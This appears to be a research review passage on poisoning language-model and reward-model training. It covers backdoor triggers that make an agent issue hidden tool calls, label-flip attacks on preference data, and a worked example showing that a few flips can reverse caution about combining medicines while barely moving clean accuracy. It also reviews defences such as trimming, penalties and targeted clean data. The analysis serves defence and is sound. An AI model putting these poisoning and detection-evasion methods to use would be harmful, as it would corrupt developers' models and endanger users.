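*SilentCall* (2026) tested the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data separately, in 161 training runs on the language model Qwen3-4B. The attack taught an agent to make hidden calls to outside tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up almost half the data, while runs with about 1,000 or more often succeeded. The share of poison had no consistent effect. The number required depends on the behaviour and the setting, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model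 produce gibberish.

In *SilentCall*, clean examples kept the behaviour tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden. Similarly, when the linear model has too little clean data to constrain the general weight, the poison changes that weight as well as the interaction, and the effect spreads to prompts without the trigger.

General damage to a model depends on the share instead. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text of language models at random and measured the relative increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts clean text less well. The increase Δ approximately followed

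$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

Both C and the exponent a grew with model size. A larger C increases the damage, but a larger a reduces it because the poison rate ε is below 1. Larger models are therefore damaged more than smaller ones only when ε is above a certain threshold.

Halder and colleagues also show that the usual first-order calculation can't fully explain this curve. In their version, poison changes the parameters by −εH⁻¹g, where g is the difference between the poison's average gradient and the clean data's. Near the best parameters for clean data, the loss is flat to first order, so the damage should grow as ε², quadrupling when the poison doubles. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they attribute to heavy-tailed data, where rare examples carry much of the useful information. A model that learns from rare examples, as it must to do well, is also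 exposed to rare poison.

None of these studies trained a reward model, so they do not settle whether a fixed number of comparisons is enough to plant a trigger in one.

### Training length, adapters and regularisation

Stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty on large weights. If the loss has curvature μ along a direction and each training step has size η, the weight in that direction covers a fraction 1 − (1 − ημ)ᵗ of the distance to its final value in t steps. For a feature that many comparisons share, with ημ = 0.5, the weight covers 97% of the distance in five steps. For a rare feature, with ημ = 0.01, it covers 5% in five steps and 63% in a hundred. A short training run should therefore limit a rare trigger more than a general preference for length.

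The experimental results fit this pattern, although they come from different kinds of model. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* reports that the two bigger models changed most after three to six passes through the data, and proposes stopping early as a possible defence. The bigger models also needed fewer steps to reach a given error rate, so a stopping point that protects a small model might be too late for a large one. By contrast, of Wang and colleagues' reward models, the one trained for a single pass favoured longer responses most often.

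The order of the data can also matter. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples used for one training step. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. Training on clean data afterwards slowly weakened the trigger, but the rate varied in ways they could not explain.

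Low-rank adapters reduce the number of parameters that a flip can change, but there is little direct evidence on how they affect spread. Bowen and colleagues used the same kind of adapter for all their open models, so their results can't show whether full training would be more or less vulnerable, which they recommend testing. An adapter can still have far more parameters than there are comparisons, as in Min and colleagues' reward model, so using one does not by itself prevent memorisation.

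A penalty limits how far one flip can move the weights, but it can also make the model worse at separating triggered prompts from ordinary ones. This may have happened with IPO, the preference-training method that best resisted the attacks of Fu and colleagues. On prompts without the trigger, the targeted quality changed by about 12 points on average with IPO and 6.5 with DPO. That would be expected if IPO tied the change less closely to the trigger, but the comparison used only one language model, and the reported score doesn't show whether the untriggered answers got better or worse.

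## When shared parameters strengthen a targeted attack and when they weaken it

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, each with a cautious response and a blunt one. Ten annotators compare each pair, and nine prefer the cautious response. An attacker wants the reward model to prefer blunt responses. The number of labels the attacker has to flip depends on which parameters the comparisons share.

If every response has its own score, reversing the preference on one prompt takes five label flips. Four would split the labels five to five and leave the margin at zero. Flipping more labels would still not affect prompts outside the dataset.

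If the model has a single feature, caution, it learns one weight from all 10,000 comparisons, 9,000 of which favour caution. An attacker who flips 4,001 of those 9,000 makes the weight negative, and the model then scores blunt responses higher on every prompt, including new ones. The flips can be anywhere in the data, so the attacker could put them all on 445 prompts and still reverse the model's ranking on the other 555.

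When prompts share a feature, an attacker needs 800 times as many flips to reverse a single prompt. Reversing all 1,000 prompts, however, takes 4,001 flips instead of 5,000, and the same flips also reverse every unseen prompt.

Now suppose two of the prompts are about combining medicines, and the model has a second feature that represents caution on that subject. Only 20 comparisons contain this feature, and 18 of them favour caution. Flipping the labels on nine of those 18 reverses the preference, and the reversal carries over to any later prompt about combining medicines.

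In general, if n comparisons contain a feature and a share p of them favour it, reversing it takes about n(p − ½) + 1 flips. If only 12 of the 20 medicine comparisons had favoured caution, three flips would have been enough. Shared parameters pool clean evidence as well as poison, so a feature is harder to reverse when more clean comparisons contain it and when those comparisons agree more strongly.

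### Rare in training, common in use

An attacker gains most from a feature that is rare in training and common in use. If a pharmacy chain deploys the model and 5% of its customers' prompts are about combining medicines, nine flips reverse the preference on all of those prompts, or 0.56% of total prompts per flip. The attack on caution in general reverses the preference on every prompt but needs 4,001 flips, or 0.025% of prompts per flip. The narrow attack therefore affects about 22 times as many prompts per flip, mainly because combining medicines is 25 times as common a subject in use as in training.

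These counts assume no penalty on large weights. With a penalty, the general weight on caution helps protect the rare case, because the medicine weight has to become strongly negative to cancel it. With a penalty of λ = 1, the attack takes 11 flips instead of 9. With λ = 5, flipping all 18 favourable labels still leaves a margin of 0.09 in favour of caution.

A penalty that helps the model resist narrow attacks also makes it slower to learn real exceptions. If all 20 annotators had honestly preferred blunt answers about medicines, the model with λ = 5 would likewise have scored those answers lower.

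### Injecting comparisons to impose a policy

An attacker who injects comparisons leaves the clean ones in place and has to outweigh them. In the example, this takes 8,001 injected comparisons for caution in general and 17 for caution about medicines, assuming the injected and clean comparisons have difference vectors of equal length.

Nika and colleagues analyse a more ambitious attacker, who wants the trained model to follow a chosen policy on every prompt. Their reward model is linear, with a penalty λ on large weights. The attacker knows the whole setting and can write a pair of responses with any difference vector.

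Let w* be the weights the attacker wants. At w*, the clean comparisons and the penalty push the weights away, and the injected comparisons have to cancel this push. An injected comparison with margin x contributes x/(1 + eˣ) along w*, which is at most 0.278, reached at x = 1.28. At smaller margins, the contribution falls because the difference vector has a smaller component along w*. At larger margins, it falls because the model already fits the comparison, which shrinks the comparison's gradient.

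When a prompt leads to a single response, as in a chatbot, the bound of Nika and colleagues on the number of injected comparisons becomes

$$n_{\text{injected}}\le\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\lVert w^*\rVert^2+2n\lVert w^*\rVert}{0.278}\right\rceil,$$

where n is the number of clean comparisons. For λ = 1 and weights of length 2, the bound is 15 with no clean data and about 144,000 with 10,000 clean comparisons. The second figure is so large because the bound lets every clean comparison resist with the greatest possible force in the worst possible direction.

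In this work, the terms that grow with the dataset size n are in upper bounds, which show how many injected comparisons are enough for an attack. They don't show that an attacker needs that many, although Yang and colleagues cite the work as showing that the number needed grows linearly with the dataset. For the feature about medicines, 17 injected comparisons are enough even if the developer adds a million comparisons on other subjects.

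The same paper does prove a lower bound for DPO, but it becomes weaker as the dataset grows:

$$n_{\text{injected}}\ge 2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2(0.278)}\big(\lVert\theta^{\dagger}-\theta_{\mu}\rVert-\sqrt{\varepsilon'}\big)^2\right\rceil-n .$$

Here θ† and θ_μ are the parameters of the target policy and the reference model, and ε′ is a tolerance. With λ = 1, a distance of 10 and a negligible tolerance, the right side is 360 − n, so the bound is useless for any dataset of 360 comparisons or more. With 10,000 comparisons, the distance would have to exceed about 53 for the bound to be useful.

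Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible than RLHF as the target moves away from the reference model. Their argument depends on this lower bound, so it applies only when the dataset is small or the target is very far from the reference model. They consider this restriction reasonable because an attacker's target often differs greatly from the reference model, but it excludes most attacks that poison a large preference dataset to change one narrow behaviour.

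Shared features can also make a policy hard to impose. If the features barely distinguish the attacker's preferred response from the alternatives, the weights must be very large to separate the responses. When the developer does not keep the language model close to a reference model, the bound without clean data grows with the inverse square of a number that measures this separation, so halving the separation quadruples the bound.

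### The cheapest set of flips

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* starts from an attack that already works and examines how few label flips would produce the same reward model. The analysis assumes the attacker knows the features and can change the share of annotators who prefer each response by any amount, including fractions of a label. It also assumes the developer finds the exact minimum of the expected loss.

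An attacker can sometimes produce the same model with fewer flips, because different sets of flips can have the same total effect. Imagine a model whose only feature is length, trained on 100 comparisons that favour the longer response and 100 that favour the shorter one, with the same difference in length in every comparison. If an attack flips ten of the first hundred and four of the second, the four cancel the effect of four of the ten on the gradient. Flipping only six of the comparisons that favour the longer response therefore gives exactly the same model.

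To state the general bound, let δ list the original attack's change to each label, and let Pδ be the part of that list that affects the weights. The cheapest equivalent attack costs at least

$$\frac{\lVert P\delta\rVert_2^2}{\lVert P\delta\rVert_\infty},$$

where the denominator is the largest entry of Pδ in absolute value. In the length example, every entry is 0.03 in size, so the bound is 200 × 0.03² / 0.03 = 6, which the six flips achieve. The cost is never higher than that of the original attack. In simulations with random features, the method saved flips when there were at least about five times as many comparisons as features.

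The paper also proves that adding features can never reduce the number of flips needed to reach a fixed target. Each feature adds a sum that the flips have to match, leaving fewer ways to substitute one flip for another. The paper therefore suggests that reward models with more features are more robust.

The theorem applies to a fixed target, so it is consistent with the medicine example, where adding a feature cut the attack from 4,001 flips to nine. The added feature created a new target, because a model with only the general feature cannot prefer blunt answers about medicines and cautious answers elsewhere. A richer set of features therefore makes narrow targets possible, while making broad ones harder to reach, or at least no easier.

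To test the method, the researchers started with RankPoison, the attack that flips labels to favor longer answers, at a poison rate of 5%. They then calculated a smaller set of flips, not necessarily drawn from RankPoison's, that should produce the same reward model. They trained language models with DPO on each version of the data. The last two columns show how much longer these models' answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

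| Dataset and model | Features | Flips saved | Added length, all flips | Added length, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 5,120 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
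| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 5,120 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

As the theory predicts, the method reduces the number of flips more for the larger dataset and less for models with more features. On a third dataset, with 3,820 entries and fewer training comparisons than features, it did not reduce the number at all. On HH-RLHF, some of the attacks with fewer flips were also weaker. For Phi-3.5-mini, the attack with 30% fewer flips had only half the effect of the original. The calculation treats the features as fixed, but DPO trained the whole network in these tests.

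If training can also change the features, then in the developer's worst case the attacker needs far fewer flips, because the flips may have to match only one weighted sum instead of one for each feature. The paper describes this result as conservative because it requires training to settle on exactly the features that suit the attacker.

### How the directions of difference vectors limit an attack

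Yang and colleagues ask when a given number of flips, K, cannot work. They study DPO with fixed features, a penalty on large weights and an attacker who knows the features. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the weights the attacker wants. The gradient shifts from the flips must cancel g to within a tolerance ε, so whether K flips can work depends on how large a total shift they can produce.

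The answer depends on how similar their directions are. Ten vectors of the same length that point the same way add up to ten times that length. Ten at right angles add up to only √10, or 3.2, times it. If B is the length of the longest vector and μ is the largest cosine similarity between any two, ignoring sign, no set of K flips can succeed when

$$(\lVert g\rVert-\varepsilon)^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

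Yang and colleagues measured μ on two sets of 401 comparisons from SHP, one sampled at random and the other chosen to contain dissimilar comparisons. The table applies the bound to a gradient ten times as long as the longest vector, with no tolerance.

| Largest similarity μ | Fewest flips the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 0 (all at right angles) | 100 |
| 0.263 (dissimilar SHP comparisons) | 19 |
| 0.807 (random SHP comparisons) | 12 |
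| 1 (at least two exactly aligned) | 10 |

The table keeps g fixed, so it doesn't establish that similar comparisons make attacks easier. In a real dataset, the clean comparisons also push against the attack in similar directions, which makes g longer. With the single feature for caution, all 10,000 vectors align, and g is 4,000 times as long as each of them when the margin reaches zero. The bound then requires 4,000 flips, which is exactly the number needed.

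With separate scores, bringing all 1,000 margins to zero also takes 4,000 flips, but the bound requires only 127. The bound is loose because μ depends on the two most similar comparisons in the dataset. The ten comparisons on each prompt have identical difference vectors, so μ is 1 even though comparisons on different prompts share nothing. Large datasets almost always contain near-duplicates. Yang and colleagues give a second condition that avoids this problem by using the whole set of vectors. It requires 1,600 flips here, still well below 4,000.

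Even a tight bound would cover only one set of target weights. Many sets of weights make a model prefer blunt answers about medicines, and the attacker can choose whichever is easiest to reach. To guarantee that K flips cannot reverse a preference, a developer would have to rule out every such set.

The SHP experiments test whether Yang and colleagues' methods can find a good set of flips, not how many flips a realistic goal requires. The researchers chose flips at random, then set the target to what those flips would produce, so a successful attack always existed. With ten hidden flips among 401 comparisons, a method that repeatedly picks the best-matching comparison found more of them in the dissimilar set than in the random set, where it more often picked a similar comparison instead.

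In a smaller test by Yang and colleagues, both methods found all seven hidden flips among 50 comparisons. The policy trained on the recovered flips differed slightly from the one trained on the hidden flips, and training on the flipped labels moved the policy about 19 times that far from the clean one. In other tests, the trained policy hardly changed even when a method missed many of the hidden flips. Perhaps similar flips can replace one another, as the cost analysis predicts, although Yang and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of comparisons.

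### Side effects that expose an attack

The broader the feature, the more an attack damages the model's other judgements. The table shows results for the earlier dataset with 90% agreement, assuming that the held-out comparisons contain each feature as often as the training data do.

| Training comparisons with the feature | Flips needed | Poison rate | Fall in clean accuracy (percentage points) |
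|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 0.09% | 0.16 |
| 200 | 81 | 0.81% | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 801 | 8.01% | 16 |
| 10,000 | 4,001 | 40.01% | 80 |

The attack that needs the fewest poisoned comparisons is also the hardest to notice. With 2,000 held-out comparisons, chance often moves measured accuracy by more than half a point, so a fall of 0.16 points would not stand out from this noise. The trigger experiments also produced large changes on triggered prompts and almost none in clean accuracy.

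For the pharmacy, however, accuracy on customers' prompts would fall by four points, because 5% of them are about combining medicines. A held-out set taken from the training data doesn't show this drop, because medicines are as rare there as in training. A developer can catch it by testing on prompts that resemble actual use, or more easily by reporting accuracy separately for each subject, since the number correct out of 50 held-out comparisons about medicines would fall from about 45 to about five.

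Attackers can also try to cancel side effects, but this usually takes more flips. Suppose the earlier example with two features, length and number of examples, had 100 times as much clean data. By the first-order calculation, 100 flips against longer responses would lower the weight on length by 0.286 and raise the weight on examples by 0.143. To lower the weight on length by the same amount without changing the weight on examples, the attacker would need about 114 flips against length and 29 against examples, a total of 143.

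If some comparisons favour a response that is both longer and richer in examples, flipping 29 of those and 86 that differ only in length has the same effect, for a total of 115 flips. The number of flips needed to hide an attack therefore depends on which difference vectors the dataset contains. An attacker who injects comparisons can write ones with the difference vectors the dataset lacks.

### More clean comparisons where coverage is thin

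A developer can protect a rare feature by collecting a small number of extra clean comparisons that contain it. If trusted annotators add 80 comparisons about medicines and again favour caution nine times out of ten, an attacker needs 41 flips instead of nine to reverse the preference. Adding 80 comparisons on other subjects instead raises the number of flips needed to reverse the general preference for caution from 4,001 to 4,033, and leaves the number for medicines at nine.

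This helps against an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels, such as a single annotator, but much less against one who can corrupt a fixed share of all labels, including the new ones. The second attacker had to flip 45% of the medicine labels before and 41% afterwards.

The developer also has to find out which features have thin coverage. To help with this, the developer can calculate zᵀH⁻¹z, which estimates how much flipping a comparison would lower its own margin, for pairs of responses to users' prompts without labelling them. In the example with one weight for medicines and another for all other subjects, it is 0.56 for a pair about medicines and 0.0011 for any other pair. Ranking recent prompts by this number would show where new labels would help most.

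The ranking would miss a secret trigger, because ordinary users never type it, and any interaction that a neural network learns only during training.

### DPO training designed to resist flips

More clean data is not always available, so researchers have also tried changing the training method. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, by the same three researchers as the work on limits to K flips, proposes removing the K comparisons with the longest difference vectors before training. Flipping a label reverses the comparison's difference vector without changing its length, so an attacker who only flips labels cannot influence which comparisons the developer removes. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives less weight to those with the longest vectors.

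The method has a guarantee that covers every possible choice of up to K flips among N comparisons. Let s₍ⱼ₎ be the size of the gradient shift from the comparison with the j-th longest difference vector. Then the gradient after trimming and poisoning differs from the clean gradient, averaged over comparisons, by at most

$$\Delta=\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}.$$

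The first term is the error from discarding comparisons, which is there even without an attack. The second is the effect of the flipped comparisons that remain. The trained weights then differ from the clean ones by at most Δ/μ_G, where μ_G is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction in which training can change the weights.

The guarantee requires fixed features, a value of K at least as large as the true number of flips, and weights that stay within a bounded region during training. Its main weakness is that the bound divides by the curvature μ_G, which is small for a rare feature, so the bound becomes loose. In the medicine example, with separate weights for medicines and other subjects and difference vectors of length 1, Δ is 0.0027 for nine flips. The curvature for medicines is at most 0.00018, so the bound allows the weights to change by 15, while a change of only 2.2 reverses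 the preference. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out the attack that has the largest effect per flip.

A penalty on distance from the starting weights adds curvature but also bias. As the penalty grows, the bound approaches the radius within which the analysis already assumed the weights would stay.

In the main experiment, the researchers used 160,000 training comparisons from SHP with fixed features and flipped 30% of the labels. They measured how much each defended policy differed from the policy trained on clean data by KL divergence, so lower is better. The targeted attack was designed to move the weights from their starting point in the direction opposite to clean training.

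| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips on the longest vectors | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO (corrects for random noise) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO (built for shifts in the data) | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

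Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons it removes. Against the targeted attack, it was worse than no defence because it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, along with many clean ones. The penalty provided most of the protection against this attack, and adding trimming to it helped modestly. rDPO was best against random flips and worst against targeted ones because its correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. WDPO did best against the targeted attack, but its policy was almost as far from the clean one when there was no attack.

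The no-attack figures for trimming apply only when the developer knows there are no flips. To measure the effect of overestimating K, the researchers also trimmed 30% of a clean dataset. The divergence was 0.018, or 0.007 with the softer version. On three datasets, trimming with a penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. At lower poison rates, the defence could change the policy more than the attack did.

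That is a serious limit, since Wu and colleagues promoted a chosen response with a poison rate of 0.3%. The experiments also provide little evidence about narrow attacks. KL divergence averaged over ordinary prompts would barely change if a preference about medicines were reversed, and it does not show whether the attacker's chosen response won.
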